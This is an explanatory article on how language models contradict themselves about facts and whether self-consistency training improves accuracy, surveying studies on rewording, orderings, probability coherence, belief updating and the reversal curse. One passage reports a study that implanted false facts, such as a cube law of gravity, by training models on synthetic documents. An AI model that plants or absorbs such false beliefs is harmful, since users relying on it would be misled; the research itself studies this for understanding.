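# Contradictions in language models' knowledge of the world, and whether self-consistency training makes that knowledge precise

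## What does it mean for a language model to contradict itself about the world?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and use them to continue or answer a user's text. A model contradicts itself about the world when it gives two or more answers to factual questions that cannot all be true. Contradictions are useful to researchers because at least one of the answers must be wrong, even when nobody knows which. Some researchers propose training models to give consistent answers, hoping this will also make the answers more accurate.

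Suppose a model correctly places the Austrian city of Innsbruck at 47.27° north and 11.39° east. In separate conversations, it says that Innsbruck is 140 km from Munich, that it is 120 km from Salzburg, and that Munich is the nearer of the two. By the model's own distances, Salzburg would be nearer. The distances also conflict with the coordinates, because Munich is just under 100 km from that point in a straight line and Salzburg just under 140. Each of the four answers looks reasonable alone, and the coordinates and the choice of Munich as nearer are correct, but the four cannot all be true.

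These answers are invented, but researchers have run tests of the same design. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) asked an early open model, LLaMA 13B, for the coordinates of cities and separately for the distance between each pair, then worked out positions from the distances alone. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks involving coordinates. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% at computing the distance between two given points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at naming the city at a given point, scored only 23.0%. Knowing where places are and calculating with coordinates seem to be partly separate abilities, which may explain how the two kinds of answer can disagree.

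### Probabilities, training and belief

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To produce an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x, written p(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The user normally sees one random draw, or sample, from this distribution over answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less probable tokens.

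The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in passages of existing text, and each adjustment makes the actual token a little more probable. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with a high reward more probable. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually score each answer on its own. Such training therefore doesn't directly penalize a conflict between two answers.

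Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that they do, because people naturally take a model that names Paris as the capital of France to know that fact, and knowledge is a kind of belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) borrows a behavioural definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text that fits it, when asked. This definition is awkward for studying contradictions, because a model that contradicted itself on a point would have no belief about it. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can show whether a model has beliefs. They look inside the network for a representation that is accurate, coherent, the same across subjects, and used to produce the model's output.

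A thinner sense of "belief" is enough for studying contradictions. A model's belief is the answer or probability it gives when asked a factual question in different ways. Using the word doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

Whether one belief lies behind a model's many answers is an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this by asking each model about 500 cases, with 16 different prompts for each case. The cases came from three areas: kidney-disease screening, a party game with hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. For every case they inferred a single hidden number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80–95% of the time for the most capable models, but did much worse for weak models.

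Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's weights do not fully determine its beliefs. They had two models reason about a case before stating a probability, and about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to sample. The same model can therefore reach different beliefs in two conversations.

### Kinds of consistency

Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for describing how language models contradict themselves. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2019 to 2025 and finds many narrow definitions of consistency, some of which contradict each other.

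The simplest requirement for consistency is that a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated. A model that dates a treaty to 1648 in one conversation and 1658 in the next doesn't meet this requirement. Some of these failures come from the temperature setting. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency by making the model output tokens it normally wouldn't.

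A reworded question should also get the same answer. *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models* (2025) quotes the usual definition of consistency, from Elazar and colleagues (2021): "invariance under meaning-preserving alternations". "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and "*Middlemarch* is the work of which novelist?" should produce the same name, and so should the same question in German. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) turns this last requirement into a formal test. The test translates the question, has the model answer in the second language, translates the answer back, and compares the resulting distribution of answers with the one from asking directly. The two distributions need to match only within a tolerance, after a temperature adjustment, because the translations add randomness.

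Other requirements link questions with different meanings. Negation requires a model not to accept both a claim and its denial. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaMA-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. Implication requires a model to accept what follows from its other answers. Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?"

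Ordering works in a similar way. If A is north of B and B is north of C, then A is north of C. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) check this by asking a model about every pair of places in a set and drawing an arrow for each answer. If the answers are consistent, the places can be lined up so that every arrow points the same way. A contradiction appears as a loop, from A to B to C and back to A. No two answers in that loop conflict, so a test that compared only two answers at a time would miss it.

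Degrees of belief have to follow the rules of probability. A model that gives 70% to rain tomorrow and 50% to no rain breaks these rules, because the two must sum to 100%. The model's decisions should also fit its probabilities. Smolin and Wilder consider a model that gives an event a 60% probability but turns down a 2:1 bet on it. If the bet wins two points or loses one, it gains points on average at any probability above one third, and at 60% the average gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. Refusing looks incoherent, although risk aversion could also explain it.

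Finally, a model should not assert a claim in its own writing and reject the same claim when it evaluates a text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, including that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (the true law uses the square). The resulting model applied the false law when it solved physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

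Two answers can differ without contradicting each other. "About 100 km" and "97 km" can both be true, and a model should change its answer when a conversation gives it new evidence. The number of contradictions researchers count therefore depends on how much difference they allow.

### Consistency, accuracy and calibration

True statements never contradict one another, so a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent. But a model can be consistent and still wrong, like the one Lin and colleagues imagine, whose fully coherent picture of the world puts every country at the North Pole with an area of one square metre.

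A third property, calibration, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model states 80% confidence in each of a large set of answers, about 80% of them should be correct. The four models in this table are invented. Each answers ten yes-or-no questions in two wordings and states the same confidence for all 20 of its answers.

| Model | Questions with matching answers | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Description |
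|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 100% | consistent, accurate, calibrated |
| B | 10 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 95% | consistent, often wrong, overconfident |
| C | 10 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 60% | consistent, often wrong, calibrated |
| D | 6 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 80% | inconsistent, mostly right, calibrated |

Model D contradicts itself on four questions and is still right more often than B or C. Making D consistent means keeping one answer to each of those questions and dropping the other, which removes the contradictions whether or not the remaining answers are right. If D keeps the right answer every time, it scores 20 out of 20. If it keeps the wrong answer every time, it scores 12, and if the choice is random, its expected score stays at 16.

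Measuring a model's accuracy or calibration requires an outside source of correct answers, but checking its consistency does not. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" must still sum to 1 to be consistent. Because the check doesn't use the truth, it is also limited in what it can establish. Herrmann and Levinstein note that other properties of a sentence, such as being something most Westerners believe, can satisfy the coherence conditions about as well as truth does.

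The overlap between consistency and accuracy also makes improvements hard to interpret. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore compares methods separately on pairs of answers where both are correct, one is correct, or neither is. If a question has only one right answer, two correct answers always agree and a correct answer never agrees with a wrong one, so any extra agreement that does not come from accuracy must appear among the pairs where both answers are wrong.

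### Voting on answers and training for agreement

The term "self-consistency" became popular through self-consistency decoding, a method that involves no training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning before each answer. They sampled 40 attempts at each problem and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Because the method doesn't change the model's weights, a user who samples a single answer afterwards gets the old accuracy.

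Voting over a model's sampled answers works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread over seven wrong answers at 10% each, the correct answer wins the vote. But if one wrong answer has 40%, that answer wins, and taking more samples makes the wrong result more certain. The guide's claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples therefore holds only for questions where the model's most common answer is correct.

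Self-consistency training changes a model's weights by rewarding agreement among its own outputs, without telling it the right answer. Pres and colleagues describe a general version that scores how well the answers to related questions fit together. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, study methods that turn the majority vote into a reward. After such training, a single sample should already reflect the agreement.

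### Two meanings of "sharper"

The hope is that self-consistency training will make a model's roughly correct picture of the world more precise. "More precise" can mean that the model's answers vary less or that they are closer to the truth. Training may reduce the variation without bringing the answers closer to the truth, and the central question is when it does both.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the responses it already scores most highly, such as the most probable ones. They stress that a model cannot create information it lacks by training on its own output. It may still improve, because models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, and training can bring out knowledge that ordinary sampling misses. A study by He and colleagues finds that sharpening helps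 when a model's initial confidence correlates with correctness, and fails badly when it does not.

A small experiment shows how far the two meanings can diverge. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked two models, both now old, 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers had a standard deviation of about 18 m from north to south, but their average was 316 m too far north. GPT-4o's answers varied by about 153 m, around an average that was 214 m too far north and 39 m too far east. Gemini's answers therefore varied less but were on average further from the column. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that the estimates are biased towards better-known landmarks north of the column, such as the Golden Roof.

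The square of the typical error is the square of the average offset plus the square of the spread. The typical error is 268 m for GPT-4o and 317 m for Gemini. Training that moved every answer onto the model's own average would remove the spread but leave the offset, so the model would give the same wrong location every time. GPT-4o's error would fall to about 218 m, while Gemini's would fall by only 1 m.

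## How often do current models contradict themselves?

The rate of self-contradiction depends heavily on the test. In studies from 2025 and 2026, leading models chose the same option every time on about nine in ten questions from a law-school admission exam, while GPT-4o often bet against its own forecasts. Small models contradict themselves far more than large ones, and some of the highest published rates come from models that were small or already old when researchers tested them. Several measures also count ordinary mistakes, uncertainty or random sampling as contradictions, which affects the rates they produce.

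### Repeating the same question

The simplest test is to repeat a question word for word. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business and marketing papers was true or false. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini, a small model, in mid-2025. Accuracy, judged against the papers' findings, rose from 76.5% to 80%.

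| Answers to ten identical prompts | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The 72.9% is the share of hypotheses that ChatGPT got right all ten times, as The Brighter Side of News correctly reports in *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*. Ammon News, in *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think*, instead presents it as the share of consistent answers. The share of hypotheses with ten identical answers was higher, at 86.8% in 2025, because it also includes those that ChatGPT always got wrong. ChatGPT contradicted itself on the other 13.2%.

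Much of this consistency came from a tendency to answer "true". When a paper had not supported a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini gave the right answer only 16.4% of the time. Together with the overall accuracy of 80%, this implies that the papers supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, so a program that always answered "true" would have been perfectly consistent and almost as accurate as ChatGPT.

The forced choice between "true" and "false" also makes an uncertain model contradict itself. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 70% and the program samples ten answers at random. All ten will match only about 3% of the time, although the model's probability never changes. At 99%, all ten will match about 90% of the time. Repeating a question therefore mostly measures how close the model's probabilities are to 0 or 1.

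Leading models are much more consistent on questions with a clear answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), models answered each question from the American law-school admission test five times. Leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92–97% of the questions in an official 77-question test, and on 89–95% of a larger set of 1,037 questions. For small models, the figure was only 35–45%. When a leading model got a question wrong, it usually chose the same wrong option all five times, so its errors produced almost no contradictions.

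Results are less stable on questions designed to trip models up. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, compares a model's average accuracy with the share of questions it reliably gets right over repeated runs. GPT-5.4 averaged 70.7%, and its reliable share was 7.7 points lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher average, 74.3%, but its reliable share was 16.3 points lower, putting it below GPT-5.4's.

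### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. The models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain contradictions in their answers. Because a careless rewording can change the question, the researchers discarded any version that failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators agreed that 92–98% of about 1,250 question pairs asked exactly the same thing.

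Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but in the worst case, 47% of the groups of equivalent questions produced conflicting results. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the figure was about 40%. Its average accuracy fell by only two points because gains on some questions largely cancelled losses on others.

These figures only approximate the number of contradictions. On the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted a conflict whenever the grades differed. They therefore counted a wrong answer and a refusal as a conflict, although the two don't contradict each other. They missed contradictions between two different wrong answers, because both received the same grade.

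Some rewordings also require a step of logic. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 yes-or-no questions, with "cannot be determined" as a third option, and four variants of each. One kind of variant replaces a rule with its contrapositive, so that "if it is raining, the ground is wet" becomes "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Another adds a double negation. In April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got both the original and all four variants right for only 60.3%. The second figure was 86.6% for GPT-5.4, 86.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 89.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 96.9% for o4-mini, an older model built for reasoning.

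This measure counts any wrong answer as inconsistency, even if all five answers are wrong in the same way. But scattered mistakes cannot explain the result for GPT-5.4-mini. If it had answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would have got all five right about 95% of the time. Its failures were concentrated in the logical variants. It answered 98.7% of the passive-voice versions correctly, but only 84.6% of the double negations and 72.4% of the contrapositives.

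Failures like these may reveal little about a model's knowledge of the world. One test question is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" A model that answers "no" has probably mishandled the double negation, and there is no reason to think it has the fact about cats wrong.

### Putting places, dates and relatives in order

Contradictions about dates and places are more informative about a model's knowledge of the world. In 2025, Lin and colleagues applied their test for loops to 12 models, asking about each pair of items in both orders. The inconsistency score is the number of answers that conflict with the best-fitting order of the items, divided by the number of pairs.

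Each pair has two answers, so the score is twice the share of answers that conflict with the best possible ordering. A model that always named the first of two cities as the more easterly would score 100%. Lin and colleagues approximated the best ordering because finding it exactly takes too much computation, so the score they report is an upper limit.

| Model | Ancient dates | Recent dates | US cities, east–west | US cities, north–south | Family tree |
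|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% | 25.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 56.1% | 50.1% | 83.9% | 17.9% | 71.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.1% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 43.5% | 57.8% |

The last three models in the table are old and have 7 or 8 billion parameters (weights). Their east–west scores are especially poor partly because many models mishandle negative longitudes, for example when they compare −82° with −91°. A model can make this arithmetic mistake even if it knows where both cities are. Size did not guarantee consistency, since Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, scored about 75% in both directions on the cities.

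For the family-tree column, Lin and colleagues gave each model ten relationships among 11 people and asked it to work out the rest. The given relationships determine the right answers, so this column, unlike the others, shows an ordinary error rate. In one error, DeepSeek-R1 made the same person both the great-grandfather and the grandmother of others in the tree.

### Probabilities that do not fit together

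Probabilities allow a finer measure, because a set of them can be slightly or badly inconsistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treated a model's probabilities as prices for bets. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists only if the prices break the rules of probability. They asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in each possible range, using a separate conversation for each range.

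In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a result in either range. The first two add up to 0.7833. A trader could buy a bet on each narrow range, sell a bet on the combined range, and gain 0.0334 whatever the stock did. Spread over the three bets, the profit is about 0.011 per unit staked.

This profit also equals the largest change that any single probability needs when one makes the whole set coherent with the smallest possible changes. It averaged 0.002, or about 0.2 percentage points, for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, it averaged 0.199, or about 20 points.

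Accuracy varied much less than coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then used GPT-OSS-120B to look for causes. 95% of its answers were identical over five runs, so sampling noise was not the main cause. Adding questions that linked two stocks raised the incoherence by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average for one stock. Because adding questions can never lower this measure, they also compared question sets of equal size, and answers to the more closely linked sets were still less coherent. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", had a larger effect. They made the probabilities less coherent, in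 some cases by a factor of about ten.

Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 ranges in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. The model could therefore give nearly coherent probabilities, but it didn't when the questions arrived separately, as they do from different users.

How a probability is read out also affects the result. In September 2026, Li, He and Li (*Beyond Calibration*, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. Each of their 160 items was a short passage or a summary of medical research with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should add up to 1.

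Jev's probabilities for a statement and its denial added up to a total that was off from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen, the average error was 0.293 when researchers took the probability of "yes" from the model's next-token probabilities, and 0.122 when the model wrote its probability as a number. The two methods also erred in opposite directions. Qwen rejected both a statement and its denial in 196 of the 480 pairs by its token probabilities, and accepted both in 47 by its written ones. A large part of the measured contradiction therefore depends on how researchers measure the model's belief.

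Jev was still not coherent. Variation between its answers to identical questions would produce an average miss of only 0.013, about a fifth of the miss Li and colleagues found. Jev also gave the three labels probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, so it did worse with three options than with a statement and its denial. The comparison covers only one language model, with its reasoning turned off. Li and colleagues note that in another study, GPT-5 followed the rule for statements and denials almost perfectly.

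### Calibrated but incoherent

A model can be well calibrated and still break these rules. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) describe a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. They built a set of coherence tests, which they call CoherenceBench in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a version of the paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

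One test uses questions that need two steps, such as finding the author of a book and then the author's birthplace. A second version supplies the correct answer to the first step, which should make the question easier. The researchers measured the confidence of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking in three ways: by asking for a number, by reading the probability of "true" when the model checked its own answer, and by counting how many of 16 sampled answers agreed. Agreement between samples was by far the best calibrated, yet by this measure the model was more confident on the two-step version in 31% of cases.

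The other two methods looked more coherent only because they gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%. If a model is certain of everything, its confidence hardly ever falls when a question becomes easier. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) found a similar effect in small models of up to 7 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the measured incoherence was sometimes close to zero because the model was almost fully confident on most questions.

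The 31% figure probably overstates how often the model was incoherent. With only 16 samples, chance can make the harder question appear to have the higher confidence. An error in the first step can have the same effect. A model that wrongly attributes an obscure writer's book to Charles Dickens may be sure where the book's author was born but much less sure where the obscure writer was born. Those two levels of confidence don't conflict, even though the model is wrong about who wrote the book.

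### Updating beliefs and acting on them

When a model learns something new, it should also change its probabilities by the amount Bayes' rule gives. For example, a patient might have a 30% chance of diabetes and then get a test result that is twice as likely in people with diabetes as in people without it. The chance should rise to (0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1), or about 46%.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on real patient records. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements and recorded its probability of diabetes, then showed it the rest and recorded the probability again. They also asked the model how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate from those answers and the first probability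 what the second should have been. The typical gap between the model's second probability and the calculated one (the square root of the average squared difference) ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The results suggest that the gap comes mainly from the models updating badly, rather than from misjudging how likely the measurements were. For every model except GPT-4o, the calculated probability predicted the real diagnoses better than the model's own updated probability did. For most models, the updated probability was even worse than the model's probability before the new evidence. The size of the gap is less certain, because the models had to answer with a single letter and the researchers took the probability from that token. Li and colleagues found their highest rate of contradiction when they measured probabilities in this kind of way.

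In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability of future events and then let them bet at the odds of a prediction market. A model should bet on an event if its stated probability is higher than the market's. No model bet consistently with its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. A model might reasonably move its estimate part of the way towards the market's after seeing the odds, but that would only justify a smaller bet, not a bet on the other side.

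The models' choice of side was fairly stable when the researchers changed the goal of the betting, so the bets were not simply random. The models seem to have followed one consistent pattern when stating probabilities and another when betting. A similar mismatch appeared when a user told a model its answer was wrong. A consistent model would keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model always does this, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama scored 0.59 or 0.04, depending on how the researchers measured its confidence.

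### Do size and reasoning help?

Larger models usually contradict themselves less when they answer a repeated question or compare dates and places, but this isn't true of every kind of consistency. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. The larger models were often less consistent than the smaller ones on implication and on chains such as "A is before B, B is before C". All three model families did poorly on negation and on the rule that a thing cannot be in two places at once.

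The evidence on rewording is also mixed. In Matta and colleagues' results, the spread in confidence between equivalent questions rose from 0.25 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.63 for one with 70 billion. But they describe larger models as more sensitive to wording in one place and smaller models as more sensitive in another, and they tested only 35 facts. A very weak model can also look stable because its confidence is equally low for every wording.

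Reasoning before answering helps most when the prompt contains all the necessary facts. Lin and colleagues described a fictional map by giving the position of each place relative to the one before it. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, had error rates of about 72%, while o4-mini, which does, had at most 3%. But when the models had to recall real dates, GPT-4o was slightly more consistent than o4-mini. Reasoning can help a model combine facts correctly, but it may not help much if the model remembers them poorly.

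Gu and Chen compared the same models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's share of fully correct question groups from 60.3% to 85.4%, but GPT-5.4's share stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions with words such as "all" and "some", because it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions that had a definite answer. When questions of that second type are excluded, reasoning raised its overall score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

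Other gains from reasoning were smaller. In *BrainBench*, reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three points, and Claude did worse on some kinds of question. When Matta and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small, old model, to think step by step, its confidence on two-step questions became much more consistent with its confidence on the separate steps, but its sensitivity to wording barely changed.

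Strong models are therefore most likely to still contradict themselves across questions they answer separately, because they can't check one answer against another they don't see. Andrews and Sarkar's test asks its questions separately, and newer models did not clearly do better on it. With each provider's default reasoning settings, neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 was as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B, which was about a year old at the time.

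## Why does ordinary training leave contradictions in place?

Ordinary training doesn't compare a model's answers with one another. It can remove contradictions indirectly, by making every answer correct, but this requires text that covers each fact in many forms. Without that coverage, a model may learn that A is B without learning that B is A, or learn to recognise a fact before it can recall it. Other contradictions come from the text, because its writers disagree, and from users, whose opinions can change a model's answer.

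### Scoring each answer alone

When developers fine-tune a model on examples, the loss for a question x with correct answer y is −log p(y | x). This loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, and training lowers the total loss over all the examples.

This total only adds up separate losses, so a model can lower its loss on two related questions and still contradict itself. Suppose the training data include "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" with the answer "yes" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" with the answer "no". The probabilities below are invented.

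| | Before training | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" to the Danube question | 60% | 90% |
| Probability of "no" to the Rhine question | 20% | 40% |
| Total loss | 2.12 | 1.02 |
| Gap between the two probabilities | 40 points | 50 points |

The loss falls on both questions, but the model's most probable answer to each is still "yes". Its two estimates of the probability that the Danube is longer even move further apart. Training until both losses reached zero would remove the contradiction, but only because the data contained both questions.

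The training loss does not always reveal this kind of gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on plain sentences stating invented facts, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". They then tested whether each model could produce the name when asked, and whether it could judge a suggested name as right or wrong. A gap between the two abilities could open, peak and close again while the loss fell steadily.

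Pres and colleagues accept that a large enough model trained on enough data may become consistent through ordinary training, mainly if the process that generates the data has certain regularities, the model is expressive enough to capture them, and the data covers enough cases. They doubt that the last condition will be met. Developers have used most of the text they can easily get, and models still contradict themselves.

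This argument rests on the current state of the field, and it doesn't show that more data would fail to remove contradictions. Developers can write synthetic text to fill gaps, and larger models usually contradict themselves less on repeated questions and on the order of dates and places. But coverage is a problem for facts that appear rarely in the training data.

### Facts learned in one direction

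The best-known example is the reversal curse, in which a model learns "A is B" but cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in one group of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The researchers then asked the model about the facts in both orders.

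| Order in the training text | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the researchers gave the description and asked for the name, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one from the same data. Larger models did no better, nor did models trained on more data or on extra facts that appeared in both orders. A model such as GPT-4 could easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in its prompt, so the failure was not simply due to poor logic.

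Berglund and colleagues suggest that the weight update is "myopic". Training on "A is B" makes the model better at predicting B after A, but the update does not depend on whether the model will later have to predict A from B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the same account in terms of probabilities. A standard language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so training on "A is B" directly trains p(B | A) but not p(A | B).

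Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker because they didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama-1 models without that kind of training showed a similar difference.

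A model that fails a reversal contradicts itself only if it denies that Cruise is Pfeiffer's son or gives an answer that rules him out. If it answers that it doesn't know who her son is, it has a gap in its knowledge.

More text doesn't fully solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few words or names account for most mentions and most names appear rarely. A famous fact will probably appear in both orders somewhere, which hides the curse, but an obscure one may not. They reduced the problem by training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact.

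By 2026, researchers had several ways to overcome the reversal curse in small experiments. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) added a form of regularisation to the training data and showed that even a single-layer transformer could then learn to reverse facts. The cause of the curse is not settled, and the paper lists several competing explanations, including asymmetric weights and entangled representations of concepts.

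Even a model that answers in both directions may not have a single record of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that standard training gave almost no correct reversals, even though many other facts in the data appeared in both orders. They then hid parts of each sentence and trained the model to restore them. With this method, Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, got 45.0% of the reversals right for invented celebrities and 16.7% for comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell to zero if they never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, so the model apparently had to practise the reverse direction separately.

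Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the internal representations of each fact and its reverse. In Gemma, a simple classifier given the difference between two facts' representations could not tell whether the facts were reverses of each other or unrelated. The researchers conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so it may have missed a more complicated link, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters. If the entries are separate, correcting one need not correct the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest linking them in future training, for example with consistency constraints.

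### Recalling a fact and judging it

A model may also use different internal mechanisms to recall a fact and to judge a statement of it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

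The researchers found instead that certain attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, responded directly to whether the colour and the fruit matched. Some heads became active for "banana" and "yellow", and others for "banana" and "red". To test this, they suppressed a "yellow" signal and added a "red" one at the input to these heads, and the model's answer changed from "yes" to "no".

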